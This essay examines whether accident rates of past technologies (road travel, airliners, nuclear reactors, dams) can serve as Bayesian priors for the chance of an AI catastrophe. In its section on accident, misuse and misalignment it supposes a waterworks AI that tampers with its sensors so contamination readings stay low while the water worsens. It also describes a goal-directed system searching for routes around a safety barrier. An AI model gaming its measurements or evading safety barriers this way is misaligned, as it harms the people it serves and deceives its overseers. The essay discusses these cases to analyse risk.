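# Accident rates of past technologies as a guide to the risk of AI catastrophe

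## What an accident base rate is and how it becomes a prior

A base rate is how often something happens among comparable cases. Engineers, insurers and regulators keep base rates for accidents, such as crashes per flight or core-melting accidents per year of nuclear reactor operation. Some forecasters now use these figures as a starting estimate, or prior, for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a global disaster, because AI has no comparable record of its own. The AI Incident Database lists over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). None comes close to a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population (some 80 million people) within ten years.

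On most subjects, competitive forecasters start with how often an event occurred in a set of past cases, then adjust for whatever is peculiar to the case at hand. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this method against the main alternative, telling a story about the future. Vivid stories are usually too specific to be probable, and they tend to follow one short chain of causes, while real disasters have several.

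### Rates, severity and reference classes

Road travel is a good example because the United States keeps thorough records of it. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, projects that 36,640 people died in crashes on American roads in 2025, when vehicles covered about 3.32 trillion miles. The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of use during which accidents could happen. Dividing deaths by exposure gives the rate, here 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The division matters because the raw count depends mostly on how much people drive. About 12% more people died on the roads in 2025 than in 2014, but the rate in 2014 was almost the same, at 1.08.

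Strictly, 1.10 is a death rate. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, while a death rate also depends on severity, the harm that one accident does. A death rate can fall because drivers crash less often or because each crash kills fewer people on average. The distinction matters little for cars, since a crash rarely kills more than a few people. But frequency and severity have to be measured separately for a technology that goes decades without a death and then kills thousands in a night.

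A driver estimating their own risk could start with the national figure, but the rate varies by state. NHTSA reports 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.52 in Mississippi. If each car travels 12,000 miles a year, that is about one death a year for every 14,600 cars in Massachusetts and one for every 5,500 in Mississippi. The rate also varies by age. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, gives drivers aged 16 to 19 a fatal crash rate per mile just over three times that of drivers aged 20 and over. A seventeen-year-old in Massachusetts is therefore in a low-risk group by state but a high-risk group by age.

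Each of these groups is a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a probability for a new one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains the idea with car insurance and supposes that the choice of past data might shift an accident estimate by "say, 20%". The gaps between states and between ages are much wider than that. A narrower class does not always give a better estimate, because it contains fewer events. Rhode Island's rate fell from 0.68 to 0.47 in a single year as deaths dropped from 52 to 37, but it would be rash to conclude from so few deaths that its roads had become a third safer.

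The rate from the chosen class then serves as a prior, the probability a forecaster assigns before considering evidence specific to the case. An insurer starts the seventeen-year-old at the rate for similar drivers and adjusts it once there is a driving record.

### When nothing has happened yet

The division gives an implausible answer for the events that matter most here. Say a forecaster lists 20 past technologies that might have caused a global catastrophe and finds that none did. Zero divided by 20 is zero, but hardly anyone thinks the chance for the next technology is exactly zero. Statisticians call this the zero-numerator problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss it in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using examples such as a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality.

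The usual way out is Bayesian. Instead of a single value for the unknown probability p, the forecaster starts with a distribution over all the values p could have, and then revises it on the evidence. The convenient choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a+b). Its two parameters have a plain reading: starting from Beta(a, b) is like having already seen a events in a+b trials. After r events in n real trials the distribution becomes Beta(a+r, b+n−r), and the probability of an event on the next trial is its mean:

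(a + r) / (a + b + n)

With no events, r is zero and the estimate is

a / (a + b + n)

Two priors are common in this work because they look neutral. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to values near 0 and 1.

| Record | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| No events in 20 trials | 0.5/21 = 2.4% | 1/22 = 4.5% |
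| No events in 100 trials | 0.5/101 = 0.5% | 1/102 = 1.0% |
| One event in 20 trials | 1.5/21 = 7.1% | 2/22 = 9.1% |
| Five events in 20 trials | 5.5/21 = 26.2% | 6/22 = 27.3% |

(The word "prior" does double duty here. The beta distribution is a prior for the rate among past technologies. The percentage that comes out, say 2.4%, then becomes the prior for the new technology, before anyone looks at what is special about it.)

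The table also shows why the choice of prior matters so much when nothing has happened. With five events in the record, the two priors give nearly the same estimate, because five is much larger than the 0.5 or 1 that the prior adds to the count. With no events, the numerator is just a, which is twice as large for the uniform prior as for the Jeffreys prior, so the uniform prior's estimate is about twice as large. More trials without an event shrink both estimates but don't bring the ratio between them closer to 1. It is 1.9 at 20 trials and almost exactly 2 at 100. A forecaster could make the estimate as close to zero as they liked by choosing an even smaller a. Another problem, which Winkler and colleagues stress, is that symmetric priors like these put half their weight on values of p above 0.5. A forecaster who uses one is therefore claiming, before looking at the record, that there is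 a 50% chance that technologies of this kind cause a catastrophe more than half the time.

An example from Winkler and colleagues shows how badly a neutral prior can do. Radiologists have long used an injected dye that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The first report on a new dye covers 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction. The zero-event formula gives a risk of 0.30% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.59% under the uniform one. Both estimates are higher than the old dye's rate, even though the trial had no reactions. Winkler and colleagues instead build the prior from the old dye. They set its mean at 0.15%, add the judgement that the new risk is 95% likely to be under 0.75%, and arrive at Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. With this prior, the estimate after the trial is 0.022%.

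This turns a base rate into a prior, and it is clearly an improvement, though perhaps not quite as good as it looks. If the new dye were exactly as risky as the old, there would be a 78% chance of all 167 patients escaping unharmed, so that result should not cut the estimate sevenfold, as it does here. The cut is so large because a beta distribution with such a small *a* puts most of its weight very close to zero, whatever its mean. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines this problem in general. In its example the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the prior's mean is exactly right, yet the resulting intervals contain the true value only around 10% of the time. A rate borrowed from a reference class sets the prior's mean but not its shape, and when no events have been recorded, the estimate depends heavily on the shape.

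Some people prefer to be cautious and quote an upper limit. If the true probability is p, the chance of n trials without an event is (1−p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The Rule of Three therefore takes 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit after n trials without an event, which gives 15% for 20 trials and 3% for 100. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that only two of the common neutral priors, the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner, conform with this rule, and they favour the uniform prior.

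An upper limit is a poor input to a longer calculation, however, because a figure that looks cautious can make a bad outcome seem less likely. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three researchers behind the dye example, tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders that had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. The chance that she was ill comes out below 2% if the Rule of Three limit is used as the false-alarm rate, but about 5% with the researchers' best estimate of 1 in 14,000.

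The forecaster must also decide what counts as a trial. Dividing the record into smaller units makes little difference to the estimate. If each of the 20 technologies has been in use for 50 years, the forecaster can count 1,000 technology-years instead of 20 technologies. The Jeffreys prior then gives 0.05% per year, which accumulates to 2.4% over the next 50 years, the figure in the table. The length of the list makes a large difference. Going from 20 technologies to 100 cuts the estimate nearly fivefold, and someone has to decide which inventions belong on the list. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a forecasting exercise on the Effective Altruism Forum that uses the Jeffreys prior, acknowledges that its list of threatening inventions is subjective and that its extinction estimates depend heavily on the prior.

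Even calendar time may not be the right measure of exposure. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before, so if exposure were measured by economic growth, each recent decade would contain far more of it than earlier decades did. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* raises this possibility but finds no obvious sign of it in the data so far.

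### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Accident statistics cover only some of the ways AI could do great harm. For example, an AI system that controls the chemical dosing at a city waterworks could cause harm through an accident, misuse or misalignment. If a faulty sensor reports too little chlorine and the system adds far too much, that is an accident, meaning unintended harm from a fault, a mistake or an unforeseen interaction. If an intruder instructs the system to poison the supply, that is misuse, because a person chose the harm and used the AI to cause it. If the operators train the system to keep contamination readings low and it learns to tamper with the sensors while the water gets worse, that is misalignment, which means an AI system is pursuing something its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment does not require a malfunction. Grey and Segerie describe misaligned systems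 as working exactly as programmed while pursuing the wrong goals.

The survey divides the main causes of AI risk a little differently, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Systemic risk is harm that builds up as AI spreads through society, for instance when power collects in a few hands. The survey lists accidents below these, as a factor that makes every other risk more likely and more severe. That is reasonable for a survey of AI, but a comparison with aircraft or chemical plants needs a separate category for accidents, since most of the events in the historical records are accidents.

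An AI catastrophe, then, is a global catastrophe caused by AI systems, or a lasting loss of human control on that scale. Grey and Segerie use a different threshold, reserving "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of humanity and allow recovery, and "existential" for risks that do not allow recovery. The choice of threshold affects what the historical record shows. No technology has ever caused a catastrophe at a threshold of 1% of world population, according to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. All seventeen events on its list were wars, famines or epidemics. This result depends partly on classification, because a death in battle is counted under the war rather than the weapon. A lasting loss of control could in principle happen with few deaths, and accident tables for dams or airliners do not record it.

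### A valve that sticks and a system that searches

A relief valve on a pressure vessel opens when the pressure climbs too high. Occasionally one sticks because of corrosion, dirt or poor maintenance. Engineers can measure how often this happens, and the frequency stays much the same when they fit a second valve beside the first. If each valve sticks once in every 100 times it is needed, and the causes are unrelated, both will stick together once in 10,000. If the valves share a cause of failure, such as a bad batch of steel, multiplying the two rates gives the wrong answer, but even then the failures are not deliberate.

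A goal-directed system selects actions because they lead to an outcome, and changes them when something gets in the way. Suppose a safety barrier has many possible routes around it, each with a 1% chance of being open. A random fault that follows one route gets through 1% of the time. A system that can try 100 routes around the same barrier finds at least one open 63% of the time, if their chances are independent. Many AI systems don't pursue outcomes this way, and their failures may look much like the valve's.

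People who have tried to put numbers on AI risk disagree about whether accident frequencies measured on valves, aircraft and reactors can serve as a prior. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI has no reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses past inventions as a reference class, but warns that an AI able to act on its own is likely to do more damage than an accident would.

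## Accident counts in aviation

Commercial aviation has the longest reliable record of a falling accident rate, which makes it the strongest case for estimating risk from past accident counts. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers 998 million departures between 1959 and 2025 and lists 645 fatal accidents. It counts only jets heavier than about 27 tonnes and excludes sabotage, hijacking and military action. It also omits jets built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China, for lack of data. The series starts too late to include two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, that broke up in flight in 1954.

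### Fatal accidents per flight and deaths per passenger

The fatal accident rate for jets fell from above 35 per million departures in 1959 to below five in 1969, according to Boeing data reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. Boeing charts the later decades without printing the worldwide values, but they can be estimated from other figures in the same document. Its regional counts and rates imply about 285 million departures in 2016–2025. Boeing also reports that departures rose 22% and the fatal accident rate fell 60% from the decade before.

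| Period | Departures (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | about 480 | about 550 | 1.15 |
| 2006–2015 | about 234 | about 63 | 0.27 |
| 2016–2025 | about 285 | 31 | 0.11 |

At five fatal accidents per million departures, the 33.1 million departures of 2025 would have led to about 165, roughly one every two days. Boeing lists three for the year. Its count omits the worst crash, Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people in June, because investigators have not yet classified the cause.

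Passengers care about a slightly different number. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates the probability that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass died on the flight. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, reports his latest update, written with Jan Reig Torra. Unlike Boeing's figures, theirs include deliberate attacks.

| Period | Passenger death risk per boarding |
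|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade, but the pace has varied. The risk fell by a factor of 1.7 between the second and third periods and 2.9 between the fourth and fifth.

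### Before the jets

Records from the 1920s to the 1940s are patchier, and most give rates by distance flown. On British and Dutch airlines in the early 1920s, one passenger died for every 2.7 million passenger-miles, according to Time's *Aeronautics*. The British Air Ministry counted one accident causing death or injury per 357,000 aircraft-miles in 1919–1924 and one per 1,279,000 in 1925–1929, according to the newspaper item *One Accident*.

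Safety on American airlines improved unevenly in the 1930s. Time's *Science* lists 22 million passenger-miles per death in 1933, 10 million in 1936, 22 million again in 1938 and 82 million in 1939. At the end of 1938, a forecaster would have seen no progress in five years. The 1939 figure rests on only nine deaths, so luck may have played a large part in it. The rate for 1945, calculated from the newspaper item *Safety Record*, was 45 million passenger-miles per death.

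Around 1930, published statistics disagreed about whether flying was safer than driving. League of Nations statisticians, whose figures appear in *World's Air Travel*, calculated that cars were 16 times safer than aircraft per passenger-mile, and trains 100 times safer. A New York stockbroker's review, reported in *Aeroplane Flying*, made flying look half as deadly as driving. Of 173,405 airline passengers in 1929, 18 had died, or 10.38 per 100,000, against "a rate of 20.9 for automobile accidents". The car figure is presumably a yearly rate per 100,000 people, since as a risk per journey it would mean that one car trip in 4,800 ended in a death. If so, two flights in 1929 carried about the same risk of death as a full year's exposure to car accidents.

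### Flights, miles or years

Experts still disagree about which unit to use for aviation accident rates. Barnett notes in *Measure for Measure* that the Wall Street Journal has used fatal accidents per million departures in one story and per 100,000 flight hours in others. He adds that US accident investigators have used deaths per 100 million passenger-miles, partly to allow comparison with ground travel.

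The main argument for measuring accidents per flight is that danger is concentrated around takeoff and landing. Boeing estimates that landing takes about 1% of the time on a 90-minute flight, yet it accounted for 35% of fatal accidents in 2016–2025. Cruising takes 57% of the time and accounted for 10%. A flight twice as long is therefore much less than twice as dangerous, and any rate per mile or per hour makes long flights look safer than short ones. Such rates also overstate safety improvements when flights get longer. According to Boeing totals reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, the average jet flight lasted 1.8 hours from 1959 to 2014. The average was 2.4 hours in 2025. That increase would cut the accident rate per hour by about 22% even if the rate per flight stayed the same.

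*Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) shows that counting flights can also overstate the risk to a typical passenger. Barnett used to calculate the risk of death on a randomly chosen flight, weighting each crash by the share of passengers killed. But in 2008–2017, the aircraft that had deaths on board carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 for all scheduled flights. For rich countries, the per-flight measure gave a risk of 1 in 21.6 million, while the per-boarding measure, which Barnett now prefers, gives 1 in 28.8 million.

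Aircraft of American carriers had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and three in 2000, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*, a nearly sixfold drop. The distance they flew grew almost sevenfold over the same period, so the rate per mile fell about 38-fold. Estimating the chance of a disaster in the next ten years requires the yearly number of accidents, which is the rate multiplied by the amount of use, so fast growth in use can cancel out a falling rate.

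### Regions and generations of aircraft

Boeing does print fatal accident rates by decade for each region, sorted by the airline's home country. Per million departures, they are:

| Region | 1996–2005 | 2006–2015 | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and Central America | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Asia and Pacific | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Middle East | 2.10 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
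| South America | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The table leaves out Africa, where the counts are very small. Western and Central Africa had no fatal jet accidents in the last decade, but the region's airlines made only about half a million departures. At the world rate, that many departures would lead to an average of 0.06 fatal accidents, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from the zero. The region's rate for accidents of all kinds was 23 per million departures, against about 1.1 worldwide.

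Researchers can also redraw regional groups after seeing the accident data. Barnett began with three groups of countries that had worked well in earlier decades, then found that China's risk in 2008–2017 was 1 in 79.6 million boardings, compared with 1 in 7.4 million for the rest of its group. He moved China and Eastern Europe into the safest group. The change was reasonable, but he calculated the new groups' risks from the same accidents he had used to choose the groups. Groups chosen this way tend to look more distinct than they are, and any forecaster who picks a reference class after seeing the outcomes has the same problem.

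Accident rates range most widely when broken down by type of aircraft. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations and gives ten-year average rates of 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights. The first two averages date from about 1981 and 2008, when those fleets were shrinking, so comparing them with today's aircraft mixes the effect of design with that of decades of improvement in training, airports and air traffic control. The last two cover the same ten years, so comparing them is fairer, although Airbus has an interest in the result because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Averages for a whole generation also hide differences between models. The 737 MAX, which Airbus places in the third generation, has had two crashes that killed everyone on board, a rate of 0.27 per million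 flights in Boeing's data, compared with 0.08 for the previous 737 family.

### Were 2024 and 2025 unusually bad?

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reported that airline deaths rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025) and 387 in 2025 (ICAO, July 2026). A run of crashes that began in late 2024 made many people wonder whether flying had become more dangerous.

Boeing counts three fatal accidents in 2025, ICAO four, and IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, eight. IATA includes turboprops and aircraft of 5.7 tonnes or more, and unlike Boeing it counts Air India 171. IATA's figures are the most useful for testing the trend because they contain the most events.

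If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. With λ as the expected number, the chance of exactly k accidents is

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) reports seven fatal accidents in 37.9 million flights in 2024 and eight in 38.7 million in 2025, a total of 15 in 76.6 million. The ten-year average is seven a year in 36.9 million flights, or 0.19 per million. At that rate, the expected number over the two years is 14.5 and the Poisson probability of 15 or more is 49%, so the total was ordinary.

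That test is too lenient because the ten-year average includes the two years in question and ignores the long decline. A stricter test starts from IATA's rate for 2012–2016, one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights, and lowers it by Barnett's 7% a year. This is a rough approximation, since Barnett's figure is for passenger deaths. The expected number of fatal accidents for 2024 and 2025 then drops to about 10.2, and the chance of 15 or more is about 9%. The two years may have been somewhat worse than the trend, but the evidence is weak, especially because people picked out these years after seeing that they were bad.

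The unusual year was 2023, which had a single fatal accident. IATA's ten-year rate implies 6.8, and the chance of one or none at that rate is 0.8%, so almost any following year would have looked bad by comparison. The improvement in 2025 could also be chance. ICAO calls the drop from ten fatal accidents to four a significant achievement, but if the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

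Death counts are even harder to test, because a single crash can cause many deaths. One crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths ICAO counted in 2025. Barnett considers statistical tests based on death tolls "all but useless" for this reason.

Two years of data are enough to detect a large change in the accident rate but not a moderate one. A count of 22 or more would have been surprising at the ten-year rate, with a chance below 5%. If the true rate had doubled in 2024, the chance of reaching 22 would have been about nine in ten. If it had risen by a third, the chance would have been only about three in ten, so 77 million flights would probably not have been enough to detect the increase.

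### Conditions behind the record

Aviation can measure rates this low because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and the industry has more or less agreed on what to count. IATA counts an accident only if it causes a death or major structural damage costing over $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify and the published rate understates the improvement.

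Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, also obliges states to investigate accidents on their territory and publish a report. Aviation is the best-documented technology, but its records still have gaps. IATA found final reports for only 127 of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 (63%), and for 19% of those in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate.

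The losses are also limited, because a crash that isn't a deliberate attack can kill only the people on one or two aircraft and those nearby. The 645 fatal accidents Boeing counted over 67 years killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 outside, an average of 49 per accident. Together, those deaths are about one 2,500th of the 80 million that would make a global catastrophe. Airlines could therefore learn from hundreds of accidents and keep flying.

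A technology with few trials cannot produce such a record. By the Rule of Three, it would take 75 million flights without a fatal accident to show that the rate is below the 0.04 per million of the newest jets. Those jets made about 21 million flights in 2025, so that is about three and a half years of flying. The trials also have to be ones in which the disaster could have happened. Billions of harmless conversations with an AI system are little evidence of how it would behave if it were running a power grid.

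The aviation record also can't be used to estimate severity when there is no natural limit on the loss. A forecaster can put a ceiling on the deaths from an airliner crash by counting seats. For a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, the average harm per accident may depend almost entirely on an event that has not happened yet. If the first such accident ended the use of the technology, or the society that kept the statistics, there would be no later decades in which the accident rate could fall.

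## Accident counts in nuclear power, dams and chemical plants

Accident rates for nuclear plants, dams and chemical plants are much less certain than those for airlines, which make tens of millions of flights a year. The world's nuclear plants add only about 415 reactor-years annually (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and they have had about a dozen accidents that a forecaster might count. Dams fail more often, but the best failure statistics leave out much of Asia. Nobody keeps a world list of chemical plants. Deaths in these three industries' accidents have no natural limit like the number of seats on an airliner, and the worst accidents have killed thousands of people, so they are closer than air crashes to the catastrophes a forecaster cares about.

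### Counting damaged reactors

Analysts of nuclear accidents usually count cases of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts or breaks up. The term covers accidents as different as Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, where about 50 kg of fuel melted, and Chernobyl in 1986, where the reactor exploded and radioactive material spread across Europe.

There is no authoritative public record of nuclear accidents (*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, 2014), so researchers compile their own. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) includes only commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted. It lists eight reactors in six accidents: Saint-Laurent A-1 (1969), Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania (1979), Saint-Laurent A-2 (1980), Chernobyl 4 (1986), Greifswald 5 in East Germany (1989) and three reactors at Fukushima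 Daiichi in Japan (2011). *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) reprints a longer list by the physicist Thomas Cochran, which adds the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California (1959), the small experimental reactor SL-1 in Idaho (1961), Fermi 1 in Michigan (1966) and Chapelcross 2 in Scotland (1967).

Raju measures exposure using a figure of 15,247 reactor-years to the end of 2012 from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. The IAEA now lists 415 reactors in operation, according to the German safety organisation GRS. If about that many ran throughout 2013–2025, the total at the end of 2025 was roughly 20,600. No reactor has suffered core damage since Fukushima, so the rate depends on which earlier accidents are counted.

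| What counts | Fukushima as three | Fukushima as one |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 4, or 1 in 5,150 reactor-years | 2, or 1 in 10,300 |
| Commercial reactors (Raju's list) | 8, or 1 in 2,575 | 6, or 1 in 3,430 |
| Also the Sodium Reactor Experiment, Fermi 1 and Chapelcross 2 | 11, or 1 in 1,870 | 9, or 1 in 2,290 |
| Also SL-1 | 12, or 1 in 1,720 | 10, or 1 in 2,060 |

The highest rate is six times the lowest. The last row slightly overstates the industry's accident rate because it counts the accident at SL-1, which never supplied a grid, while the IAEA's total operating time covers only power reactors.

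Raju argues that Fukushima must count as three accidents because all three reactors contribute to the operating time. He is right for estimating how many reactor cores will be lost. But one tsunami wrecked all three, so a forecaster estimating how often nuclear disasters happen should count them as one. Treating the three as independent also makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Why the published estimates differ

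Published estimates of reactor accident rates differ mostly because they count accidents differently. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues compare several post-Fukushima estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a 2016 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Cochran's first estimate, in 2011, counted 11 reactors in 14,400 reactor-years, or 1 in 1,300 reactor-years. His 2012 data give about 1 in 2,600 if the accidents he marked as questionable are excluded. Kaiser counts three accidents, treating Fukushima as one, and gets 1 in 5,000. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence count only the four reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which gives 1 in 3,600. They lower this to 1 in 5,000 because they judge the raw figure too high.

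Kaiser's 95% interval, based on one small data set, runs from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 1,600. That is wider than the range of the published estimates.

Some errors arise when an accident rate is converted into a probability. Two French writers claimed in a newspaper in 2011 that a nuclear accident in the European Union within 30 years was a statistical certainty. They divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years to get 1.2. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that a probability cannot exceed 1. The 1.2 is the expected number of accidents, and if accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one is about 70%. For France alone, with 58 reactors, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance is 39%, while the two writers claimed "near to 50%".

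### Whether reactors have become safer

All these estimates divide the number of accidents by operating time, which assumes a constant accident rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fit four models to the same ten accidents to see how much that assumption matters. The constant-rate model gives one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, and including Fukushima raises the estimate by only 8%. With a prior equivalent to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, taken from an American risk study, the estimate is about one accident per 2,300 reactor-years.

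The third model lets the accident rate change steadily over time. It estimates that the rate fell by about 11% a year, reaching 1 in 31,000 in 2011. The fourth gives more weight to recent years, and its estimate rises from 1 in 22,600 before Fukushima to about 1 in 510 after it, a 44-fold increase that the paper's abstract calls tenfold. Estimates based on the same ten accidents therefore differ by a factor of 60.

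Rose and Sweeting (2016), by contrast, find little or no effect of learning from experience, depending on which accident database they use. They estimate one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could happen within a decade. None has happened in the decade since, but at their estimated rate there was about a one in three chance of a decade without one, so this is only weak evidence against their estimate.

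The absence of core damage since the start of 2012 counts against a constant rate of 1 in 1,500 reactor-years. The world has accumulated about 5,800 reactor-years in that time, and at that rate the chance of no core damage would be about 2%.

Dividing the record at 1990 also suggests that the accident rate fell. The world has had roughly 410 to 450 reactors since then, so about 15,500 of the 20,600 reactor-years belong to the later period. Five of the six accidents on Raju's list happened in the earlier one. The rate was therefore about 1 accident per 1,000 reactor-years before 1990 and 1 per 15,500 afterwards, or 1 per 5,200 if Fukushima counts as three. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of at least five of the six accidents falling in the early period would be about 0.4%. If reactors are counted instead of accidents, the chance of at least five out of eight is about 2.6%. Both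 figures slightly overstate the evidence for a fall, because the dividing line comes just after the Greifswald accident.

Another objection, from Siu and colleagues, is that worldwide rates treat reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location, operating rules and regulation. In the commission's risk models, some American boiling-water reactors are 20 times as risky as others. They conclude that global averages are too coarse for regulating individual plants, though still useful as an outside check on the models. Siu and colleagues wrote the report partly to answer critics of those models, so they were not neutral, but their point about interchangeability applies to any reference class whose members differ this much.

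### How many people Chernobyl killed

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll range from about 30 to tens of thousands. The explosion killed two workers, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. In 2005, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization later included people in less contaminated areas and projected about 9,000. A team led by its cancer research agency estimated 16,000 for Europe as a whole, and Greenpeace estimated 93,000.

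Most of this gap comes from people who received very small doses. The projections usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. If fallout raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by 1 in 20,000, it would kill 25,000 people in a population of 500 million. About 100 million people in that population would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra deaths or rule them out. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to project deaths at these doses. A forecaster who wants a severity figure for Chernobyl therefore has to choose an assumption about the risk from small doses as well as a source for the estimate.

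### When dams fail

The International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) counts a dam as large if it stands more than 15 metres above its foundation, or more than 5 metres if it holds over 3 million cubic metres of water. A failure means an uncontrolled release of water or the total loss of the structure's integrity. ICOLD's *Statistical analysis of dam failures* (2019) lists 322 failures up to May 2018, sorted by when the dam was built.

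Older dams have had longer to fail, which exaggerates the improvement. ICOLD also reports the share of failures that happened during construction, first filling or the first five years of use. The last column shows the failure rate multiplied by this share, which is a fairer comparison.

| Built | Dams | Share that has failed | Share that failed within about five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1900 | 1,588 | 4.22% | 1.3% |
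| 1901–1925 | 2,220 | 3.29% | 1.7% |
| 1926–1950 | 3,567 | 1.15% | 0.5% |
| 1951–1975 | 12,349 | 0.59% | 0.35% |
| 1976–2000 | 11,105 | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| After 2000 | 2,641 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The early failure rate of dams fell about tenfold over the twentieth century and then roughly doubled. The newest group has only ten failures. At the previous period's rate, about 4.5 would be expected, and chance alone would produce ten or more about 2% of the time. ICOLD suggests that the internet has made failures easier to detect, which may explain part of the increase. Construction in riskier places may explain some of it too. According to the magazine Down To Earth, a 2025 study in Nature Water found rising failure rates among new dams in low-income regions, especially in monsoon climates. If that is right, the safety record achieved in some countries did not carry over when construction moved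 to others.

About half of all dam failures happen in the first five years, and half of the failures in the first ten years happen in the first two. The dam and the ground under it first bear the full pressure of the water when the reservoir is filled, so hidden weaknesses tend to show then. *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (2023) also finds that the failure rate is highest in the first five years, and that for earthfill dams it rises again after about 50. *The statistics of embankment dam failures and accidents* (Foster, Fell and Spannagle, 2000) compares the soils, filters and foundations of failed dams with those of dams worldwide to look for the weaknesses that lead to failure. This comparison is needed because a feature found in many failed dams may simply be common in all dams.

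Dams are more likely to fail in their first years, so the industry's average failure rate depends partly on how many dams are new. Based on ICOLD's figures, large dams failed about 8 times per 10,000 dam-years in 1901–1925 and 0.7 times in 2001–2018. But dam building has declined by more than 90% since its peak in the 1970s, and the number of failures has declined almost in proportion, according to the University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures*. Because a smaller share of the world's dams are now in their first years, the average rate would have fallen even if each new dam were as risky as before. While a technology is spreading quickly, its large share of new units raises the average rate.

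Counts of dam failures depend on the definition of a dam as much as counts of nuclear accidents depend on the definition of core damage. ICOLD records 40 failures in 2001–2018, about two a year. *Dam Failure*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), gives more than 200 notable failures for 2000–2009, about 20 a year. The International Hydropower Association's *Dam safety* gives an average of around 50 a year, most of them at dams under 23 metres high.

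### The missing Chinese record

ICOLD found that only 0.19% of Asia's large dams were on its list of failures, compared with 0.79% to 1.46% on other continents with more than a few dams. It judged the Asian record unreliable and dropped about 23,800 dams and 11 failures from its analysis. If the discarded figures were accurate, those dams would be 19 times safer than the rest.

The Waterloo researchers tried to estimate the missing failures. They put the number worldwide at between 394 and 608 for 1965–2020, or 1.2% to 1.8% of the large reservoirs built in that time. Without China, the rate is about 0.7%. Chinese dams, which look exceptionally safe in the other set of statistics, therefore look exceptionally dangerous in this one.

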